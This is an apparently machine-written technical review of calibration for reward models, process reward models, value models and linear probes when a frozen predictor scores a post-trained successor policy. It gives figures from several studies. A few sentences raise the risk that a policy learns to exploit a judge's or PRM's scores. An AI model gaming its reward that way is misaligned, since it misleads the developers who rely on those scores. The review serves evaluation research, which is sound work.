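Berta and colleagues tested this on 176 classifiers for tabular data, using simulated labels so that they knew the true calibration error. Most methods that fitted and measured on the same labels overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, versus 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. Ordinary ECE with equal-sized bins was about as accurate overall as the new method, whose main benefit is that a clearly positive estimate is better evidence of a real error.

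### Why a low ECE is not enough

A predictor that gives every answer the successor's base rate has an ECE of zero, as the constant predictor did in the ten-answer example. LeVine and colleagues saw something similar when they replaced words in the summaries at random. Replacing a moderate number of words made the reward model overconfident. When they replaced many more, its confidence fell to match its poor accuracy, and its ECE was lower than on intact text.

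In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) obtained correctness probabilities from two versions of a 27-billion-parameter language model. One used a trained classifier on top of the model, and the other used the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. They recalibrated both with 100 labels and tested them on other models' answers to maths, science, coding and instruction-following tasks. The ECEs were almost identical, at 0.058 and 0.059 respectively, but the AUROCs were 0.809 and 0.709.

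The Brier score reflects this difference. Always guessing the base rate b gives a Brier score of b(1 − b), which is about 0.25 here because nearly half the answers were right. The two versions scored 0.184 and 0.222, so the classifier improved on a constant guess by more than twice as much. A report on a successor should therefore give the average gap, the ECE with its chance level, the Brier score next to b(1 − b), and the AUROC.

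### Splitting the results

An overestimate on one kind of question can cancel an underestimate on another, so the developer should also compare scores with accuracy by domain and difficulty. After Agnihotri and Kapoor recalibrated their classifier on maths answers alone, its ECE was 0.074 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.142 on code. Before recalibration, answers that it scored above 0.9 were right 94% of the time on MMLU-Pro but only 74% of the time on code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that a model that reads code without running it cannot detect the unusual input that makes a hidden test fail.

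Difficulty needs a measure that is independent of the answers used to test calibration, such as the levels that come with a benchmark or a separate batch of the successor's answers. If a developer samples eight answers per question, groups the questions by how many were right, and tests calibration on the same answers, even a calibrated predictor looks overconfident on questions with no right answers, because accuracy there is zero by construction. It also looks underconfident on questions where all eight were right.

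ECE is also noisier for small groups. With twenty labels per group split into ten bins, it would be around 0.2 by chance, so the average gap is more useful there.

Finally, the developer should repeat the measurement at several checkpoints, starting with the base model. Without the base model's result, the developer can't tell whether post-training caused an error or the predictor already had it. Using the same questions each time removes much of the noise from comparisons, because every checkpoint is tested on the same mix of easy and hard questions.

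### A frozen judge during reinforcement learning

Agnihotri and Kapoor carried out the most direct test of a frozen predictor on a changing policy. Their judge was an outcome reward model. They prompted it twice to assess whether the final answer was correct, once with "correct" as the first option and once with "incorrect" first, and averaged the results to cancel any bias toward the first option. They then recalibrated the judge with two-parameter Platt scaling, fitted on 1,024 labelled maths answers from Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude-3-Haiku, and froze it.

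They used the predictor's probability as the reward to train a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, with a variant of GRPO. At each of 100 steps, the small model wrote eight answers to each of 32 maths problems, for a total of 25,600 answers. They also used a program to check each answer against the key, but did not use the results in training. They then repeated the run with rewards from the softmax judge, which uses the same 27B model's next-token probabilities, with the same prompt and recalibration procedure.

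| Measured on the policy's own answers | Judge with trained classifier | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus accuracy during training | −0.06 to −0.04 | −0.13 to −0.09 |

These ECEs are far above the level expected by chance, which would be about 0.006 for 25,600 independent answers and only about 0.018 even if the eight answers to each problem counted as one. Most of the error came from scores that were too low overall. ECE is always at least the gap between the average score and the accuracy, and for the main judge that gap was about 0.05, out of an ECE of 0.074.

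The gap is the best evidence on whether post-training damaged calibration, because the answers at the first step come from the policy before any training. It stayed within 2 points throughout, so training did not noticeably change the judge's overall bias. But the ECE pools all 100 steps, so it cannot show whether calibration error grew at some scores and shrank at others.

Control runs show that the policy improved because of the judge's scores. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the main judge and to 76.9% with the answer key as the reward. Random rewards gave 72.8%, which was not a significant gain. The policy's answers grew about 26% longer with both the main judge and the answer key, so the added length probably does not mean that the policy learned to exploit the judge.

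The judge did worse on hard problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor selected the 1,758 training problems on which the original policy got at most three of eight answers right, and trained a fresh copy of that policy on those alone for 50 steps. The judge's average probability was 0.28, the true accuracy was 0.17, and the ECE was 0.11. Since the ECE equals the difference between these averages, the scores were too high across essentially the whole range. At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Because most answers were wrong, only about 58% of the accepted answers were right.

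The underestimate on the full set and the overestimate on hard problems both fit a change in base rate. The answers used for Platt scaling were right 36% of the time. The original policy got at least half its samples right on 69% of the full training set, so its base rate there was probably well above 36%. On the hard problems, its base rate was 17%. The base-rate formula therefore predicts scores that are too low on the full set and too high on the hard problems. The change in base rate cannot be the whole explanation, because AUROC also fell, to 0.89.

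Errors in opposite directions can also partly cancel in an overall average. The hard problems make up 31% of the full training set. If the scores were also 11 points too high on them in the main run, they must have been about 12 points too low on the rest to average 5 points too low overall.

On the hard problems, the reward combined the judge's probability with partial credit for the steps before the first error. It averaged 0.73 for right answers and 0.41 for wrong ones, a much smaller gap than the answer key's 1 and 0. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the same problems with the answer key, a difference within the noise of a single run.

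These results may not carry over to other predictors. The study used one random seed, one policy and only mathematics. The policy's MATH500 accuracy rose by less than 5 points, far less than the gain in Fan and colleagues' GRPO run, so this was a mild test of post-training. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy and may have known the mathematics well enough not to rely on cues specific to one model's writing. Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI, which built the judge. Each of the two judges trained its own policy, so they scored answers from different runs.

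The study also calibrated the judge on other models' answers instead of those of the policy's base model. Most developers calibrate on the base model's answers, and a predictor fitted closely to that model might start out better calibrated but lose more calibration when the model changes. The study shows that a strong judge can keep a steady bias through a short run of reinforcement learning, but it does not test a small predictor fitted to a single model.

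### Calibration and ranking in a software-engineering reward model

Agnihotri and Kapoor's softmax judge had nearly twice the ECE of the main judge, yet the policy trained with it scored 75.5% on MATH500, and the difference of 1.3 points was not significant. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in software engineering and argue that a reward model needs both a high AUROC and a low ECE.

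One study used test results as labels to train reward models that read the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue, along with the resulting patch, and output the probability that the patch works. It compared two of these models, verifiers A and B, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues. Choosing the highest-scoring of several attempts raised the share of issues resolved by similar amounts, 4.7 percentage points with A and 4.5 with B. But A was better at ranking working patches above failing ones (AUROC of 0.764, against 0.669 for B) and better calibrated (ECE of 0.077, against 0.210). When each was used as a reward, A led to steady improvement, while B made training collapse.

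The comparison does not show that calibration was the cause, because the verifiers also differed in how well they ranked attempts and in their training data. Both learned from 20,000 attempts. A's came from several agents and sources, with two successes for every failure, while B's came from a single source and an agent outside the family under test, with four failures for every success. Shum and colleagues also measured both ECEs on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max but used the verifiers to train a different model, so neither ECE measures calibration on the trained model's attempts.

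Another of their experiments suggests that part of B's calibration error came from the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. They varied this ratio while holding the size of the data fixed, and measured the results on Qwen3-Coder-Max, which resolves about 67% of the issues.

| Successes to failures in training | Share of successes | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 67% | 0.121 | 0.755 |
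| 1 : 1 | 50% | 0.157 | 0.734 |
| 1 : 2 | 33% | 0.371 | 0.736 |
| 1 : 4 | 20% | 0.299 | 0.742 |
| 1 : 8 | 11% | 0.541 | 0.738 |

ECE more than quadrupled from the top row to the bottom, while AUROC hardly changed. A predictor trained mostly on failures probably gives scores that are too low for a policy that usually succeeds, and recalibration can correct much of that error. Verifier B had the 1:4 ratio, which probably caused some of its ECE. Its weaker ranking is harder to fix. Training once with the original B and once with a recalibrated B would show how much each problem contributed.

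Shum and colleagues also give a mathematical argument. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, each attempt pushes the policy's parameters in a direction g, and the reward sets the size of the push. Let r be the reward model's score and c the true outcome, 1 or 0. The average error in the update is then the average of g × (r − c), which we can split into

average of g × (r − a(r)) + average of g × (a(r) − c),

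where a(r) is the accuracy of all attempts with score r. Calibration makes the first term zero. Shum and colleagues conclude that a calibrated reward model therefore gives the same expected update as the true outcomes, but this ignores the second term. It is zero only if, among attempts with the same score, the right and wrong ones push the policy in the same direction on average. A constant score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated and yet teaches the policy nothing.

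A high ECE isn't necessarily harmful either, because a constant added to every score cancels out in their training method, as it does in GRPO. Miscalibration matters when it changes the differences between scores within a group, for instance by moving the scores of right and wrong answers closer together. Together, the two studies suggest that ranking matters more than ECE for this kind of training. The softmax judge was poorly calibrated but ranked answers almost as well as the alternative and trained a similar policy, while verifier B ranked them much worse and failed.

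The final reward model, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 attempts. A policy rewarded with both SWE-RM's score and the test results scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one rewarded with test results alone. On Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the two policies scored 32.5% and 30.0%. A policy trained with a poorly calibrated reward model scored only 15.0% on Terminal Bench, but that reward model also had a lower AUROC and was trained on only 5,000 attempts.

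SWE-RM also tests a frozen predictor on an unfamiliar policy, on a small scale. The predictor was trained on attempts by two Qwen3-Coder models and Claude Sonnet 4. Its ECE was 0.051 and 0.047 on the Qwen3-Coder models and 0.080 on OpenHands-LM-32B, which had supplied no training data. This hints at a modest loss of calibration. Each ECE comes from 16,000 attempts at only 500 issues, so the ECE expected from chance alone lies somewhere between 0.008 and 0.045, depending on how strongly attempts at the same issue succeed or fail together.

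## Scoring questions and unfinished solutions, where the right probability depends on the policy

Two policies can have very different chances of completing the same unfinished solution. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which two language models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, had to find the smallest distance from 1 + i to a complex number z for which z − 4/z is purely imaginary. Both models derived, by nearly identical steps, that z lies either on the imaginary axis or on a circle of radius 2. The larger model then used the radius and the fact that 1 + i is inside the circle to find the distance. The smaller one switched to trigonometry and did not find the answer. After the shared steps, the chance of success was close to 1 for the larger model and close to 0 for the smaller, so no single score for that text could be accurate for both.

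### How rollouts produce the labels

To train a process reward model (PRM) to predict the chance of success, a developer has a policy write a solution, cuts it off after each step, and has the policy write N new endings (rollouts) from each cut. If K of them are correct, the label is K/N. Training then minimises

−[(K/N) log r + (1 − K/N) log(1 − r)],

where r is the PRM's score. For a single unfinished solution this is lowest at r = K/N, so the PRM learns the success rate of the policy that wrote the endings. Nothing in its input identifies that policy.

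The labels are also noisy. If a policy has a 5% chance of finishing correctly, eight rollouts will all fail about two times in three, and the label will be 0.

The table shows four invented unfinished solutions. Suppose a PRM has learned the base model's success rates perfectly, so its scores are the numbers in the second column.

| Unfinished solution | Base model's success rate | Successor's success rate | Frozen score minus successor's rate |
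|---|---|---|---|
| Only routine arithmetic is left | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| The set-up is right but a hard step is left | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.50 |
| It contains a slip that the policy may notice | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |
| It needs a theorem that neither policy knows | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

The frozen PRM underrates the successor by 20 points on average, although it makes no errors on the base model. If the successor had supplied the labels instead, the PRM would overrate the base model by the same 20 points. The base-rate formula corrects only part of the error. It multiplies all the odds by 2.33, which correctly raises 0.90 to 0.95 but raises 0.25 only to 0.44, although the successor's rate is 0.75.

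Research on PRMs has mostly dealt with scores that are too high. Qiao and colleagues point out that the scores run high because developers often generate the labels with a strong policy and then use the PRM to guide a weaker one.

### Overestimation and quantile regression

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how much published PRMs overestimate success rates. They had six language models solve problems from MATH500 and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a harder competition with 60 problems over the two years. Each model wrote eight rollouts from every unfinished solution, and they compared the success rates with the PRM's scores. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, before and after a correction fitted separately to each model. Accuracy is the share of single answers that were right.

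| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.237 | 0.152 | 2.7% | 0.284 | 0.078 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70% | 0.155 | 0.141 | 9.3% | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 80% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.131 | 0.091 | 7.8% | 0.476 | 0.076 |
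| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 |

Nearly all of the error was overestimation. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME, for example, overestimates accounted for 0.402 of the mean squared error of 0.414. On MATH500, the error was largest for the two weakest policies, as expected from a mismatch between policies. On AIME, it was smallest for the weakest policy and largest for the strongest, so something else must have contributed there. The PRM may misjudge hard problems. Its training labels also combined automatic estimates with judgements of each step, and a sound step can earn a high score even if the policy is likely to fail later.

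The correction fine-tunes the PRM on rollouts from the policy that it will score. Park and colleagues used 500 problems from the MATH training set, with eight solutions to each and eight rollouts from every step. At 20 steps per solution, that comes to 640,000 rollouts for each policy. They trained a small number of added parameters and replaced the PRM's single output with three, which predict the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success rate. The 10% quantile is a value that the true rate should fall below only 10% of the time. For quantile β, success rate p and prediction r, the loss is

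β × (p − r) if r is too low, and (1 − β) × (r − p) if r is too high.

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction that is 0.2 too high but only 0.02 for one that is 0.2 too low, so training favors low predictions. The ECEs in the table use the 50% quantile.

Simpler methods that only remap the score helped when a policy's scores were all too high, as with Llama-3.2-1B, but mostly failed on AIME. The fine-tuned PRM can adjust scores differently for each type of question and each stage of a solution. Its low ECE on AIME is weaker evidence than it looks, because the policies got at most 14% of those problems right, so a predictor that gave everything a low score would also have a low ECE.

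Park and colleagues then used the scores to decide how many answers to sample for each question. If one answer is right with probability p, then the number needed for a probability C of at least one right answer is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up. For C = 0.99, a question with p = 0.5 needs 7 answers and one with p = 0.2 needs 21. They capped the number at 64, and the original PRM chose the best answer from those sampled.

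With the uncorrected scores, the formula set an average of 1.04 answers per MATH500 question for each of the six policies. The PRM's only input at that point was the question, so it gave the same score for a model with 23% accuracy as for one with 80%. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B, got 22.8% right this way, no better than with a single answer, compared with 47.6% when it always sampled 64. With the corrected 10% quantile, it sampled 41 answers on average and got 46.2% right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B sampled 15 on average and got 83.7% right, compared with 85.4% for 64. On AIME, the formula with corrected scores set at least 91% of the maximum number of answers for every policy, which suggests that the PRM had mainly learned that these problems are hard.

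Better calibration did not make a PRM better at choosing answers. ReasonEval-7B started out fairly well calibrated, but using it to choose among 64 answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 75.6% to 62.8%, while using the poorly calibrated Qwen PRM raised it to 86.4%.

### Optimal transport and a cautious ensemble

Quantile regression fixes the quantiles in advance and can predict a 60% quantile below the 50% one, which is impossible for a real distribution. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid both problems with optimal transport, which maps one distribution onto another while moving values as little as possible in total. For single numbers, minimizing the total squared distance means matching values in order. If similar unfinished solutions have scores of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and success rates of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5,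 the method maps 0.7 to 0.1, 0.8 to 0.3 and 0.9 to 0.5. Ma and colleagues trained networks whose structure guarantees that the map preserves order, and made the map depend on the PRM's hidden state. The trained map can give any quantile without retraining.

Ma and colleagues fitted a separate map for each of the same six policies. With the Qwen PRM, the map cut ECE by an average of 70% on MATH500 and 52% on AIME. Quantile regression cut it by 47% and 25%, but they trained only a linear layer on the PRM's hidden states, a weaker version than Park and colleagues' fine-tuning. The MATH500 figures also include the data used for fitting. On AIME, ECE remained between 0.30 and 0.42 for five of the six policies. Their uncorrected ECEs were also higher than Park and colleagues' (0.77 instead of 0.51 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME), so the two studies' corrected figures are not comparable.

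The method can also make calibration worse. With Math-Shepherd, an older PRM trained only on automatic labels, it raised ECE on AIME by 48% on average. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, ECE rose from 0.220 to 0.550. Ma and colleagues attribute such failures to PRMs whose scores are already unreliable, and warn that the map is sensitive to changes in the problems.

Both corrections need rollouts from the policy being scored, but BayesianPRM, the method from Qiao and colleagues, does not. It attaches several output heads to one language model to give each unfinished solution several scores, then combines them in two stages. First, a small network trained on held-out rollouts weights each head by how reliable it is on that kind of text. The second stage multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β), where r is that head's score and β sets the degree of caution, and then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example,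 if two heads have equal weights after the first stage and scores of 0.9 and 0.5, then with β = 0.4 the lower score gets 2.7 times the weight of the higher one, and the combined score falls from 0.70 to 0.61.

Qiao and colleagues trained the heads on rollouts from the InternVL2.5 models and tested them on a newer model, InternVL3-8B, using four sets of problems with images. Average ECE was 0.186, compared with 0.257 for a standard PRM. Using their PRM to select the best of 16 answers gave an average accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 55.0% for the standard PRM and 54.3% for majority voting. Removing the second stage worsened calibration and lowered accuracy on every set, by 0.6 to 1.1 points.

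But the second stage can only lower scores, and it receives no information about the policy in use. If all the heads agree on 0.9, the combined score stays at 0.9 even for a policy that would almost always fail. For a later policy that is better than the one used to produce the labels, the scores are probably too low already, and any further lowering by the second stage would add to the error.

### Evidence on a model and its successor

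These three studies mostly compare different models. None of them trained a PRM on a base model's rollouts, post-trained that base model and then used the PRM to score the post-trained model's rollouts. They show that PRM scores can be badly wrong for a particular policy, but they don't measure how much of the error a round of post-training causes.

The closest comparison comes from Park and colleagues, who measured a PRM's ECE on two post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Meta trained one to follow instructions, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the other on solutions from its reasoning model R1. Both started from the same pretrained model and differ only in post-training, though neither is the successor of the other. On MATH500, DeepSeek's version was 21 points more accurate than Meta's, and the PRM's ECE was lower (0.131 versus 0.237). This is consistent with the rollout argument, since a more capable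 policy's true success rate is closer to an inflated score. On AIME, however, DeepSeek's version was 5 points more accurate but ECE was much higher (0.476 versus 0.284).

The argument applies to fixed text, but post-training also changes what the policy writes. DeepSeek's version may write steps that look sound on problems it still cannot solve. It also tends to write long solutions, and a token limit would make some of them fail without making their early steps look any worse. A frozen PRM therefore won't necessarily underrate an improved successor. It should underrate the successor on text that both policies could have written, but finding out whether it underrates or overrates the successor overall requires measurement.

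### Why a stale baseline does less harm than a stale reward

Value models have the same moving target, but in reinforcement learning their errors often matter less because of how the algorithm uses them. In the simplest policy-gradient method, an answer y to a question x changes the policy's parameters by

g(y) × (r(y) − b(x)),

where g(y) is the direction that makes y more probable, r(y) is the reward and b(x) is the baseline, the value model's estimate of the average reward. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so making some more probable makes others less so, and the average of g(y) over the policy's own answers is exactly zero. The baseline is the same for every answer to the question. Its average contribution is therefore b(x) times zero, however wrong it is, and a stale baseline does not bias the update.

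It does make the update noisier. If the policy is right with probability p and the reward is 1 or 0, then

average of (r − b)² = p(1 − p) + (p − b)².

Suppose the value model still predicts the base model's success rate of 0.3 on a question that the successor gets right 80% of the time. The average squared difference between reward and baseline is 0.16 with the correct baseline and 0.41 with the stale one. If g(y) has about the same length for right and wrong answers, the developer needs roughly 2.6 times as many samples for an equally precise update. *V0.5* proves a more general bound, in which the extra variance grows with the baseline's mean squared error, plus a term for its bias.

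The cancellation works only because b(x) does not depend on the answer. Some algorithms estimate value partway through an answer and use the estimate in place of future rewards, and errors in those estimates can bias the update. The problem is clearer with a frozen PRM that rewards individual steps. In the table of invented solutions, its scores are 0.50 too low for solutions with a hard step left and 0.05 too low for those with only arithmetic left. Training on these scores would push the policy towards solutions with an easy finish and away from ones it has just learned to complete. Training can also teach the policy to exploit the scores.

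Outdated scores can also make a search prune the better solution. Suppose a search can keep one of two unfinished solutions. The base model would complete the first correctly 60% of the time and the second 40%, but post-training has raised these rates to 65% and 85%. A frozen PRM still scores the first higher, so the search keeps it and has a 65% chance of success instead of 85%. Taking more samples doesn't average out this error, because the search never finishes the discarded solution.

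### V0 reads the policy's record

The usual way to keep a value model current is to go on training it alongside the policy. It is often as large as the policy itself, so this is expensive. V0, the value model from Zhang and colleagues, stays fixed and gets its information about the policy as input. To predict the success rate on a new question, it works as follows:

1. It takes 256 questions that the current policy has recently attempted, each marked right or wrong.
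2. A frozen embedding model turns each of these questions, and the new one, into a vector of 1,024 numbers.
3. An adapter, the only part that Zhang and colleagues trained, converts each vector into 1,008 features that are meant to capture what the question demands.
4. TabPFN, a model pretrained to predict missing entries in tables, reads the 256 rows of features with their results and outputs a probability for the new row.

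When post-training improves the policy, more of the recent attempts are right, so the predictions rise without any change to V0's parameters. They can rise more for some kinds of question than for others, which the base-rate formula does not allow.

Because the training data come from policies of very different strength, such a model can cut its loss a lot by learning each policy's average success rate and ignoring the question. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a ranking loss, which compares a question that a policy got right with one that the same policy got wrong. Any part of the score that depends only on the policy's record is the same for both questions, so it cancels in the comparison. The ranking loss has a weight of 0.25, and ordinary cross-entropy, which keeps the probabilities calibrated, has a weight of 0.75.

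Zhang and colleagues followed each of three models through GRPO post-training on maths problems, saving about 247 checkpoints per model. They compared V0 with two conventional value models, one that started from the base model's results and received further training at every step, and one that started from scratch at every step. The AUROC in the table measures how well each method separated the questions a checkpoint usually got right from those it usually got wrong. The squared error is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the share of ten sampled answers that were right.

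| Policy | AUROC, updated | AUROC, retrained | AUROC, V0 | Squared error, updated | Squared error, retrained | Squared error, V0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.840 | 0.757 | 0.913 | 0.113 | 0.187 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.898 | 0.710 | 0.904 | 0.098 | 0.213 | 0.098 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.830 | 0.701 | 0.879 | 0.140 | 0.144 | 0.099 |

V0 had the lowest squared error for two of the three policies. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, it tied with the updated value model on squared error and led by less than 0.01 in AUROC. V0 did best early on, with an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90 for all three policies in the first pass through the training questions, compared with 0.63 to 0.74 for the updated model.

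The updated model probably caught up because the same questions recurred during training. When Zhang and colleagues tested on questions that had not appeared in training for either method, the updated model's AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than chance. Its squared error was between 0.27 and 0.58, while always predicting 0.5 gives at most 0.25. V0 also got worse, but much less, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.71 and a squared error of 0.14 to 0.17. These results are more relevant to predicting correctness on new questions, and they show that V0 is useful but far from precise.

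V0 also had an advantage in these tests because its training data came from checkpoints of the same three runs. Zhang and colleagues applied it to later checkpoints, stronger models and harder problems than it had trained on, and its AUROC held up, but they reported no calibration figures for those tests. In a separate comparison, AUROC rose with the length of the record, from 0.54 with 32 past results to 0.59 with 128, 0.71 with 256 and 0.73 with 512. Reinforcement learning with an answer key already produces these results, but after deployment someone has to label a few hundred of the policy's recent answers.

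In one experiment, training with stale estimates of the success rate produced a policy that scored lower on four of five benchmarks than training with V0's predictions. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of samples per question between 2 and 128 according to the predicted success rate, to avoid wasting samples on groups that are all right or all wrong. On AIME 2024, the trained policy scored 50.2% with V0's predictions, 44.6% with the stale estimates, which were the success rates from the previous pass through the data, and 41.0% with plain GRPO. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the differences on the other four benchmarks were smaller. V0 gained between 0.5 and 2.8 points over the stale estimates on three of them and lost 0.5 on MATH500.

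### V0.5 checks the prediction against fresh answers

V0 can still be wrong about a question, and its prediction alone gives no warning. GRPO's group average has no such blind spot but is noisy when the group is small. *V0.5* combines the two. Let v be V0's prediction and m the share of k fresh answers that are right. With rewards of 1 and 0, the baseline is

w × m + (1 − w) × v, where w = 1 − 1 / (4k(m − v)²), or 0 if that is negative.

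The share of correct answers among k independent answers has a variance of at most 1/(4k). The method therefore uses V0 alone until the share among the fresh answers differs from V0 by more than chance could easily explain, and then shifts its estimate towards that share.

Suppose V0 predicts 0.70 and the policy writes four answers. If two are right, the difference of 0.20 is within the allowance of 0.25, and the baseline stays at 0.70. If only one is right, the difference is 0.45, w is 0.69 and the baseline falls to 0.39. A difference this large also triggers more sampling. A second formula, based on the expected gain in precision and the compute needed for another answer, sets a target of about 14 answers here. The policy writes two more at a time, up to a maximum of 16 in total, while the method recalculates the baseline and the target.

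Because w depends on the same answers that the algorithm compares with the baseline, the cancellation that holds for a question-only baseline is no longer exact. *V0.5* proves that the baseline's own bias is at most 25 percentage points with four answers. This bound is loose, but unless V0's prediction is exactly right, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/k as the number of answers k grows.

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same maths problems with either this baseline or plain GRPO, which always sampled 16 answers. The model learned faster and reached higher final accuracy with the new baseline, by more than 10% on some of the six benchmarks. Even without the extra sampling, groups of four or eight answers did better than GRPO's groups of 16 for the same total number of answers per step. Groups of one or two failed to converge. With a single answer, m can only be 0 or 1,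 so one wrong answer to a question that V0 rates at 0.70 shifts half the weight onto that answer.

The comparison leaves out the compute used to train V0, which was about 40 hours on 128 GPUs for this study. V0's training data also included earlier GRPO runs of the same Qwen3-4B model, so the experiment does not show how well V0 predicts for a policy unlike those in its training data.

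## Reusing a probe on the successor's hidden states

V0 needs a record of recent answers to estimate how good the current policy is. A probe may not need one, because it reads the policy's own hidden states, which can reflect what the policy has learned. But a frozen probe keeps the weights it learned from the base model, so its scores stay accurate only if post-training largely preserves the part of the hidden states it reads.

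### How to fit a linear correctness probe

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, fitted a probe that predicts whether Qwen3-4B-Instruct's first attempt at a programming task will pass the tests, before the model has written any code. The data were 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and the model passed 40% of them at the first attempt. The procedure has five steps:

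1. Run the model on the prompt and record the hidden state at the last token, a vector of 2,560 numbers, at one of the upper layers.
2. Label the vector 1 if the model's first attempt passed and 0 if it failed.
3. Standardise each of the 2,560 numbers, by subtracting its mean over the training tasks and dividing by its standard deviation.
4. Compress the vectors with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most. Here it kept enough of them to account for 95% of the variance.
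5. Fit a logistic regression, which finds weights w and an offset b so that 1 / (1 + e^−(w · z + b)) predicts the labels, where z is the compressed vector.

The probe's average AUROC over 50 random splits into training and test tasks was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. After Di Cicco removed the part of each of the 2,560 numbers that prompt length could predict linearly, the AUROC was still 0.842, so most of the signal comes from something other than length.

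Di Cicco chose the layer and regularisation strength by AUROC rather than calibration. With only about 355 training tasks in each split, light regularisation can let the weights grow until almost every training task scores near 0 or 1, while heavy regularisation pulls all scores towards the base rate.

Probes differ a lot in calibration, even on the model they were fitted to. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found an average ECE of 0.341 for probes that judge medical statements, even though the probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones. Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, lowered the average to 0.135. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe trained on about 10,000 answers to forecasting questions had an ECE of 0.054 on GLM-4.7-Flash,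 compared with 0.287 for the model's stated confidence.

### Shifts, shrinkage and rotation

A probe's log-odds, w · z + b, depend only on the hidden state z's position along the direction w. Post-training can therefore move hidden states any distance perpendicular to w without changing the scores. Movement along w changes the scores, and its effect on calibration and ranking depends on its form.

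Suppose half of the answers are right. On the base model, the log-odds of the right answers follow a bell curve centred on +1.125, and those of the wrong answers follow one centred on −1.125. Both have a standard deviation of 1.5. With these numbers the probe is exactly calibrated. The distance between the centres is d = 1.5 standard deviations, and for two such curves

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives 0.86. The table shows what different changes would do to the frozen probe if half of the successor's answers were right too.

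| Change in the successor | AUROC | Accuracy of answers scored 0.80 | Correction to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 80% | None |
| All log-odds rise by 1 | 0.86 | 60% | Subtract 1 |
| All log-odds halve | 0.86 | 94% | Double them |
| The direction rotates by 30° | 0.82 | 77% | Multiply by 0.87 |
| The direction rotates by 60° | 0.70 | 67% | Multiply by 0.50 |

A shift or a change of scale damages calibration alone. When the log-odds halve, the scores bunch around 0.5 and the probe becomes underconfident.

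Rotating the direction from the average hidden state of wrong answers to that of right answers damages both ranking and calibration. If each group forms a round cloud and this direction turns by an angle θ away from w, the spread along w stays the same, but the distance between the centres along w shrinks to cos θ times its former size. The groups overlap more, so AUROC falls, and the probe's original formula gives log-odds that are too extreme. Multiplying them by cos θ restores calibration but not ranking.

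Cosines change slowly at small angles, so a rotation of 30° lowers an AUROC of 0.80 by only 0.03 and accuracy by about 3 points. The actual drop can be even smaller. Suppose the average hidden states for correct and incorrect answers were 1 unit apart along the probe's direction w, and post-training adds a difference of 0.6 units in a perpendicular direction. The direction between the averages has turned by 31°, but they are still 1 unit apart along w, so the frozen probe ranks answers exactly as before. A probe refitted on the successor would rank them better because it could also use the new difference.

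### Frozen probes after distillation and fine-tuning

Researchers have mostly tested frozen probes that detect harmful requests, not ones that predict correctness. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmful-request probes on four base models using the 450 prompts of XSTest. Its safe and unsafe requests share alarming words, as in questions about killing a Python process and killing a person. Tsatsos applied each probe, along with the base model's means and standard deviations, to two successors of that model: a distilled model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1, and an instruction-tuned model from the original developer. The table gives the distilled models' results on types of prompt held out of training.

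| Base model | Rotation | AUROC on the base model | AUROC of the frozen probe on the distilled model | AUROC of a refitted probe on the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
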